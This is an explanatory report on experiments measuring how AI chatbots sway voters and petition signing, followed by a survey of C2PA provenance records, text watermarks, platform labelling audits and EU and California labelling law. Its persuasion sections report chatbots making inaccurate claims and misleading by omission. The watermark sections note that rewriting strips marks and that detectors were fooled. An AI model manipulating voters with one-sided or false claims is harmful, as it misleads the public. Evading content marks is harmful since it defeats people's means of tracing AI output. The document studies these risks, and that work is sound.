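In Canada and Poland, each chatbot moved its own group by about 5 points, roughly half the *Science* study's average effect, although the reported numbers look alike. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) puts the American effect at 2 to 3 points and notes that political advertising probably shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. But if the two American chatbots contributed equally to the gap between their groups, each moved opinion by about 1.5 points, which is closer to the effect of advertising.

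The Massachusetts result is much larger, probably because few people had thought much about psychedelics before. Even strong opponents of the measure moved almost 15 points towards it, compared with a control group. But there were few participants, and the true gap for people without strong views could plausibly be from 17 to 28 points.

Facts mattered here too. When Lin and colleagues told the chatbots to avoid facts and evidence, the gap shrank by more than half in Canada and by more than three-quarters in Poland. Without facts, the chatbot promoting the Polish conservative Karol Nawrocki moved his supporters about 3 points towards his opponent. Telling the Polish chatbots not to tailor their arguments to the individual made no clear difference, which agrees with the *Science* study on personalisation.

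Chatbots supporting the candidate further to the right made less accurate claims in all three countries. On a 0 to 100 accuracy scale, the gap was 22.5 points in the United States. In the standard conversations in Canada and Poland, it was about 2 and 6 points. Twelve other models showed the same pattern when the team had them write opening arguments for Harris and Trump. Chatbots arguing opposite sides of the Massachusetts question did not differ in accuracy.

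An AI model did this fact-checking, but bias in the model is probably not the main explanation. Its ratings of news articles matched those of professional fact-checkers well, and a panel with similar numbers of Democrats and Republicans tended to agree with its verdicts on a sample of the chatbots' statements. However, the scores mix falsehood with one-sidedness. The model gave zero to a paragraph praising Trump's integrity and to one praising Harris's transparency, though neither contained many checkable claims.

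### How long the effects last

In the *Science* study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. Lin and colleagues contacted their American participants again more than a month after the conversation, and 84% replied. People whose preference had changed during the conversation kept about a third of that change. But when the team compared the two groups again, the gap in candidate preference was too small to distinguish from zero. Both results can be true because a third of a 2.9-point effect is hard to detect. Still, the American evidence for persistence is weaker than the "one-third" in news reports suggests.

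*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is a newer study that followed people for much longer. It tested models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 against human persuaders on ten British policy issues. The AI systems moved opinion by about 13 points, compared with 8.3 for elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, and 6.9 for professional canvassers. When the team contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable.

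The experts lost mainly because they could not type fast enough. A debater took about a minute and a half to write 54 words, while the AI sent almost 300 words at once. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' speed and message length, it made about 12 factual claims in a conversation instead of 37, and its advantage over debaters who had practised against it disappeared. This is better evidence than the earlier comparison of prompts that the amount of information matters, though the limits also made the conversations less enjoyable. The result may therefore not hold for face-to-face conversation, or for a friend the voter already trusts.

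### From an experiment to an election

A persuasive chatbot changes public opinion only if people talk to it. Suppose that it moves the people it reaches by *e* points, that a fraction *r* of the effect lasts until election day, and that it reaches a share *x* of voters. Average opinion across the electorate then moves by

*e* × *r* × *x*.

If 36% of the *Science* study's average effect of 9.4 points lasts, a chatbot that reaches 2% of voters would move average opinion by 9.4 × 0.36 × 0.02, or about 0.07 points. One that reaches 30% would move it by about 1 point. Conversations long before the election would have a smaller effect by election day. In the 2026 study, 1.9 points remained after five to ten months. If the same effect remained among 30% of voters, average opinion would move by about 0.6 points.

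Both values for reach are assumptions, and 30% would be very hard to reach, since a campaign would have to hold a conversation of several minutes with almost a third of the electorate. The calculation also leaves out rival campaigns, which would cancel out much of the effect if they reached similar numbers of voters with equally good chatbots. On the other hand, someone might talk with a chatbot every week, and researchers do not yet know whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

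Hundreds of millions of people use general-purpose chatbots each week, and some of their conversations are about politics, according to Hackenburg and colleagues. That total does not measure how many voters discuss politics with a chatbot or how often. The Reuters Institute found that 10% of its respondents use chatbots for news, but this is only a rough guide because asking for news is different from arguing with a chatbot that has taken a side. Political campaigns have reportedly begun to use AI for text-message conversations with voters, which would be closer to the experiments.

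People may also behave differently outside a survey. All of these researchers paid their participants. In the *Science* study, people could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but they stayed for seven on average, so they seem to have found the conversations interesting. However, they had already agreed to take part in a study. Participants in the *Nature* experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), and this warning might have made them resist. But a referee who reviewed the manuscript, Rand's *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, pointed out that people willing to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be unusually open to new arguments, and that real campaigns face distraction and cynicism. In the 2026 contest with human experts, the researchers did not tell people whether they were talking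 to a human or an AI, and the effects were still large. That result does not show whether the effects would be as large among less willing people or in a real campaign.

### Opinions, votes and actions

People can move on an opinion scale without changing their vote. Someone who moves from 20 to 30 on a scale from Harris to Trump still prefers Harris and will probably vote for her. An average shift of one point could mean that everyone moved by one point and hardly any votes changed, or that one voter in fifty moved by 50 points and changed sides. The effect on an election result depends on how many people were close to the middle and whether they vote.

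Lin and colleagues therefore also asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day. Support for Harris was 3.1 percentage points higher among Americans who had talked with a pro-Harris chatbot than among those who had talked with a pro-Trump one. In Canada and Poland, the gaps ranged from about 6 to 10 points, depending on the candidate. The American chatbots also made their candidate's existing supporters slightly more likely to say they would vote. People stated all these intentions minutes after the conversation, and the researchers did not check who voted.

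People's opinions may not reliably predict their behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots ask British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website and entered a name and email address. The conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

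The chatbot versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that gained the most signatures. Prompting the chatbot to give information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst for gaining signatures, although it still raised signing by 16 points. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. The first experiment compared only 15 versions and the second only eight, so the team could have missed a moderate link between changing opinions and gaining signatures. But if the pattern holds, AI might affect elections as much by getting supporters to act as by converting opponents, and studies of opinion would miss much of that effect. However, signing a petition takes a minute, and the experiments do not show that a chatbot can get someone to a polling station.

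### Could persuasive AI inform voters?

The same results can support a more hopeful view. If chatbots persuade by giving people relevant facts, voters may come away knowing more. One of the *Nature* referees thought that AI could make accurate information easier to get for people who pay little attention to politics, and noted that cable news, social media and relatives are also imperfect sources. A 2026 paper by Luettgau and others, which Hackenburg and colleagues cite, found that talking with AI raised political knowledge as much as searching the internet did. Vargiu and Nai were encouraged that polite, evidence-based argument could still change minds.

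The strength of this case depends on what the conversation replaces. A chatbot that makes a few errors may be better than a misleading attack ad, but not better than a careful newspaper article. It also depends on the chatbot's accuracy. In the 2026 contest, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were much less accurate. Participants could barely tell the difference, because their sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false. Their feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

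Better fact-checking would solve only part of the problem. In a press release republished by The Good Men Project, Rand warned that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission". A chatbot could list twenty true benefits of a policy and leave out its cost. Human campaigners do this too, but a voter who talks only with one side's chatbot may hear far more of that side's case in ten minutes than any canvasser could present. Chatbots did fairly well when NPR tested them on foreign propaganda, but they had not been told to take a side.

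## Can provenance records and watermarks show people what AI has made?

AI-generated content is hard to recognise by eye, so companies and governments have tried to attach information about its origin when it is created. The main US government attempt was section 4.5 of Executive Order 14110, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It covered both genuine government material and "synthetic content", which the order defines as information that algorithms, including AI, have generated or significantly modified.

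Section 4.5 called for three documents in turn. The Commerce Department had 240 days to report on methods for tracing where content came from, labelling and detecting synthetic content, and stopping AI from producing sexual images of children or of real people who had not consented. It then had 180 days to write guidance on the available tools. After that, the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, had another 180 days to tell federal agencies how to label and authenticate what they publish.

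Only the first document seems to have appeared. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, released a draft in April 2024 and the final version, *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), in November. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the guidance for agencies was due. The revocation ended the instructions to agencies, but NIST's report stayed available because it is a survey of methods and never bound anyone. Companies also kept working on labelling standards, since they had started before the order.

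The two main techniques for recording where content came from are signed provenance records, which travel with a file, and watermarks, which are part of the content itself. NIST concluded that no single technique is enough and that most techniques might be years away from wide use on mobile devices.

### How a provenance record works

The best-known standard for provenance records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Six organisations, including Microsoft, Adobe and the BBC, started the work in 2021, according to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). The coalition's members now include camera makers, news agencies, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its records are publicly known as Content Credentials.

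Suppose a newspaper photographer takes a picture of a campaign rally with a camera that supports the standard.

1. The camera writes statements about the picture, such as the camera model and the time.
2. It computes a hash of the image, a short code that works like a fingerprint. Changing a single pixel produces a different hash.
3. It signs the statements and the hash with a secret key. Anyone can check this digital signature with a matching public key, but only the holder of the secret key can produce it.
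4. Back at the newspaper, an editor crops the picture. The editing program adds a statement about the crop, computes a new hash, attaches the camera's record and signs the whole package.
5. A reader opens the file in a checking program. The program recomputes the hash, checks the signatures and looks for the signers on a list of trusted ones. Without such a list, a forger could make a key, call it the newspaper's and sign anything with it.

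If someone later alters the picture but leaves the record intact, the hashes no longer match and the checking program reports a problem. But the record is easy to lose. An editing program that doesn't support C2PA may save a copy without it. Social media platforms usually make a smaller copy of each upload and often discard the attached data, and a screenshot is a new file without the original's record.

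A valid record shows who signed the content and what they stated about it, but not that the content is true. A photographer could photograph a screen showing an AI-made picture, and the camera would sign the result. A newspaper could also put a false caption under a genuine photograph. An editing program could have recorded the cut in Rahul Gandhi's doctored speech, but not that the cut reversed the meaning. NIST warns that provenance records can create false trust in this way.

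A missing record proves nothing either. Most existing photographs never had one, and genuine pictures lose theirs as easily as fake ones do.

AI companies use the same standard to mark what their systems produce. When the *Post* made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, the record included the phrases "Created using Generative AI" and "Issued by OpenAI".

### How a watermark works

Plain text keeps no attached record of its origin when someone copies and pastes it, so a text watermark has to be in the choice of words. In 2023 John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland published a scheme for doing this. Before the model writes each word, the scheme uses a secret key and the preceding word to split the vocabulary randomly into two halves. The model then slightly favours words from one half, which changes at every step. Readers don't notice the difference, but a detector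 with the key can work out the favoured half for each word and count how many words came from it.

Someone who doesn't know the key will pick from the favoured half about 50% of the time. If *G* of a text's *T* words come from it, the detector computes

*z* = (*G* − *T*/2) / √(*T*/4),

which measures how far the count lies above what chance would produce. For 130 words out of 200, *z* is about 4.2, and a human writer would reach that count by luck less than once in 50,000 texts. For 26 words out of 40, the share is the same 65%, but *z* is only about 1.9. Luck alone would produce that result in about one text in 25. A platform that used it as a cut-off would wrongly flag around 40,000 of every million human-written posts of that length. Short posts and comments are therefore hard to judge, although they make up much of political discussion online.

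The best known of the newer methods companies now use is SynthID, Google's family of watermarks for text, images, audio and video. In the text version, the model draws several candidate words according to its usual probabilities, and the key decides the winner of a knockout contest between them. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes a version of this method for new Claude models. The watermark replaces the random number that would normally decide the choice, so it doesn't push the model towards words it could not otherwise have chosen.

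The evidence so far is against critics who argued that watermarking must make writing worse because it influences word choice. Google gave some Gemini users watermarked answers and found no significant difference in how users rated them. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code on marking AI content, said that quality suffers only in very short texts. The drafters set that threshold at 200 tokens, or about 150 words (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*).

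The watermark is weak in factual passages and computer code because it relies on places where several words would do equally well. Anthropic acknowledges that it also can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited. A constituent who asks Claude to translate a letter to a legislator will send a watermarked letter, because Claude chose every word of the translation.

Rewriting can weaken or remove a watermark, and people who run an openly released model on their own computers don't have to add one. A detector finds only watermarks made with its own key, so someone checking a suspicious text or picture may have to try several companies' tools. In August 2026 Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, found detectors for only six of 13 companies and fooled all but one of the detectors.

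### Do platforms keep and display the marks?

A mark in a file helps voters only if the platform where they see the content detects the mark and displays a label. In October 2025 the *Post* uploaded its Sora video to eight platforms. All eight removed the Content Credentials, and only YouTube disclosed that the video was not real, in a description that viewers had to click to see. That month Indicator reported that five platforms had correctly labelled 169 of its 516 AI-generated posts, or about a third.

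Two audits in 2026 give results for each platform. Indicator repeated its test in March with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. For *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) uploaded 17 files from ten AI tools in September, but only the eight videos to YouTube.

| Platform | Share labelled, March 2026 (Indicator) | Files labelled, September 2026 (Rijsbosch and colleagues) |
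|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | not tested |
| YouTube | about 50% | 5 of 8 |
| TikTok | about a third | 10 of 17 |
| Instagram | 14% | 14 of 17 |
| X | not tested | 7 of 17 |

Instagram seems to have improved a great deal between the two audits. In September it labelled all five files from Google, Meta or OpenAI, though five is a small sample and the audits used different mixtures of tools. Progress elsewhere was less steady. In March YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's models, according to the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, but in September YouTube did not label the one OpenAI video it received.

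Most of these failures were avoidable, because 15 of the 17 September files carried a signal that freely available tools could find. Some failures happened because companies use different standards. In March, Meta marked its AI images with an older type of photo data instead of Content Credentials. Instagram, which Meta owns, recognised some of these images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not.

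Rijsbosch and colleagues also downloaded their posts where they could. The platforms had removed most of the attached signed records, but the watermarks that Google's and OpenAI's tools detect had generally survived. This is a practical reason to use both methods, as NIST had suggested, because a watermark usually survives copying and a signed record can hold more detail if it arrives intact.

In these tests, nobody had tried to remove the marks from the uploads. Rijsbosch and colleagues instead studied other people's posts, collecting 10,722 from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube and examining 500 by hand. Among 400 posts found with search terms such as "war", "flood" and "trump", they identified 43 deepfakes, using the EU's definition, which also covers invented but realistic people and events. Only 14 of the 43 carried a platform's AI label. Where view counts were available, the deepfakes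 in the sample had a median of 160,000 views.

The true labelling rate could be higher or lower. The researchers counted a post as AI-generated only if they saw clear signs, but five posts where they saw none carried a platform's AI label. Their sample is also too small to rank the platforms. Still, it suggests that labels are least common where they matter most, since the platforms labelled a far larger share of the AI content that the team found by searching for terms such as "madewithai".

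Platforms can also wrongly label a genuine photograph as AI-made. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of platforms' published policies, found only two, Pinterest and Vimeo, that let people appeal such a label. A wrong label could seriously harm a candidate who releases a genuine recording of an opponent in the last days of a campaign.

### What labels do to belief

Labels work fairly well for telling people that AI made something, but it is less clear that they help people judge whether it is true. In two experiments published in 2024, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi showed news headlines to nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. Labelling a headline as AI-generated lowered belief in it whether it was true or false, and whether a human or an AI had written it. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling it false. Ternovski and colleagues found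 similar indiscriminate scepticism when they tested deepfake warnings.

The wording of a label also affects how people interpret it. In a 2023 survey experiment in five countries, Ziv Epstein and colleagues found that people understood "AI generated" as a description of how something was made, but took "manipulated" to mean that it was misleading. A platform can apply the first kind of label automatically, but someone has to judge the content before it can apply the second, which brings back the disagreement over what is false.

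Labelling a written argument as AI-made may hardly change how much it persuades people. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues at Stanford had about 1,600 Americans read AI-written messages about policies such as geoengineering. They told some readers that an AI had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about who wrote it. The messages moved opinion by almost 10 points on average. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how much the messages persuaded people. Text watermarks may therefore do little to limit the persuasive effects that researchers have measured with chatbots.

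Rijsbosch and colleagues cite research in which labelling some AI content made people more likely to believe misleading AI content without labels. If this happens on real platforms, labelling a third of deepfakes could make the other two-thirds more believable. The researchers also cite studies in which people engaged less with posts labelled as AI, which gives creators a reason to avoid labels.

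### Labelling duties in the EU and California

Much of this labelling was voluntary until 2 August 2026, when Article 50 of the EU's AI Act began requiring companies that provide generative AI systems to mark the output in a machine-readable form. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended the deadline to 2 December for systems already on the market, and that extension has now ended. Companies that don't comply face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

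By the end of July, about 190 organisations had signed a voluntary code on how to comply, according to the European Commission (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI all signed the part for providers. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), the code calls for several layers of marking, including digitally signed metadata.

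Article 50 also requires people and organisations that use AI to make deepfakes to disclose this visibly. The duty does not cover individuals acting in a purely personal capacity, which could exempt a large share of social media users. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that the duty generally applies to text only if it is published and informs the public on matters of public interest. Text is exempt if a human has genuinely reviewed it and someone takes legal responsibility for publishing it. A newspaper whose editors check its AI-written articles would not have to label them.

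The EU's AI Act requires AI companies to mark AI-generated content, but it does not require platforms to show those marks. The Digital Services Act, another EU law, requires the largest platforms to reduce serious risks to elections and public debate. It lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one way to do this but does not make them compulsory.

California's AI Transparency Act addresses this gap more directly but more slowly. The legislature passed it in 2024 with a start date of January 2026, then delayed it to 2 August 2026. It requires companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users to put hidden marks in images, video and audio, offer users a visible label and provide a free detection tool. It does not cover text. Under the amendment that delayed the act, from January 2027 large platforms must show users the provenance data they find and must not knowingly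 strip it where keeping it is technically feasible. From January 2028, makers of new cameras and phones must give users the option of recording provenance data.

### Marking genuine content or marking AI content

Most of these rules are meant to ensure that AI-generated content is marked. A handful of companies produce much of the world's AI-generated content, so requiring them to mark it can cover billions of items without any effort from users. But the people most determined to deceive voters can choose a tool that adds no mark. Marking probably works best for the large amount of ordinary material whose makers aren't trying to deceive anyone. Labels will also become less informative as AI becomes part of everyday editing, since the same label may appear on a fake image of a riot and on a real photograph with a tidied background.

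Organizations can mark genuine content without the forger's cooperation. A newsroom, campaign or election office that wants people to believe its recordings has a reason to sign them, and it can point to the signed original when a politician dismisses real footage as AI-made. The guidance on official government content that section 4.5 called for would have been a step toward this kind of marking.

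People may start to distrust everything without a signature. Someone who films police violence on an old phone would have no record to show, and someone under a repressive government may have good reason not to attach a time and a device to a video. Bandara, who studies labelling, told the *Post* that the danger is a world in which all video and photography "has to be mistrusted until it can be positively authenticated".

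The case for signing is therefore strongest for institutions that publish regularly and can afford the equipment, such as election offices announcing polling places or results. Even then, voters need a way to see the signature. The people in New Hampshire who heard a clone of President Biden's voice on the telephone had no file to inspect, so neither a provenance record nor a watermark would have helped them unless the telephone network had checked for one.
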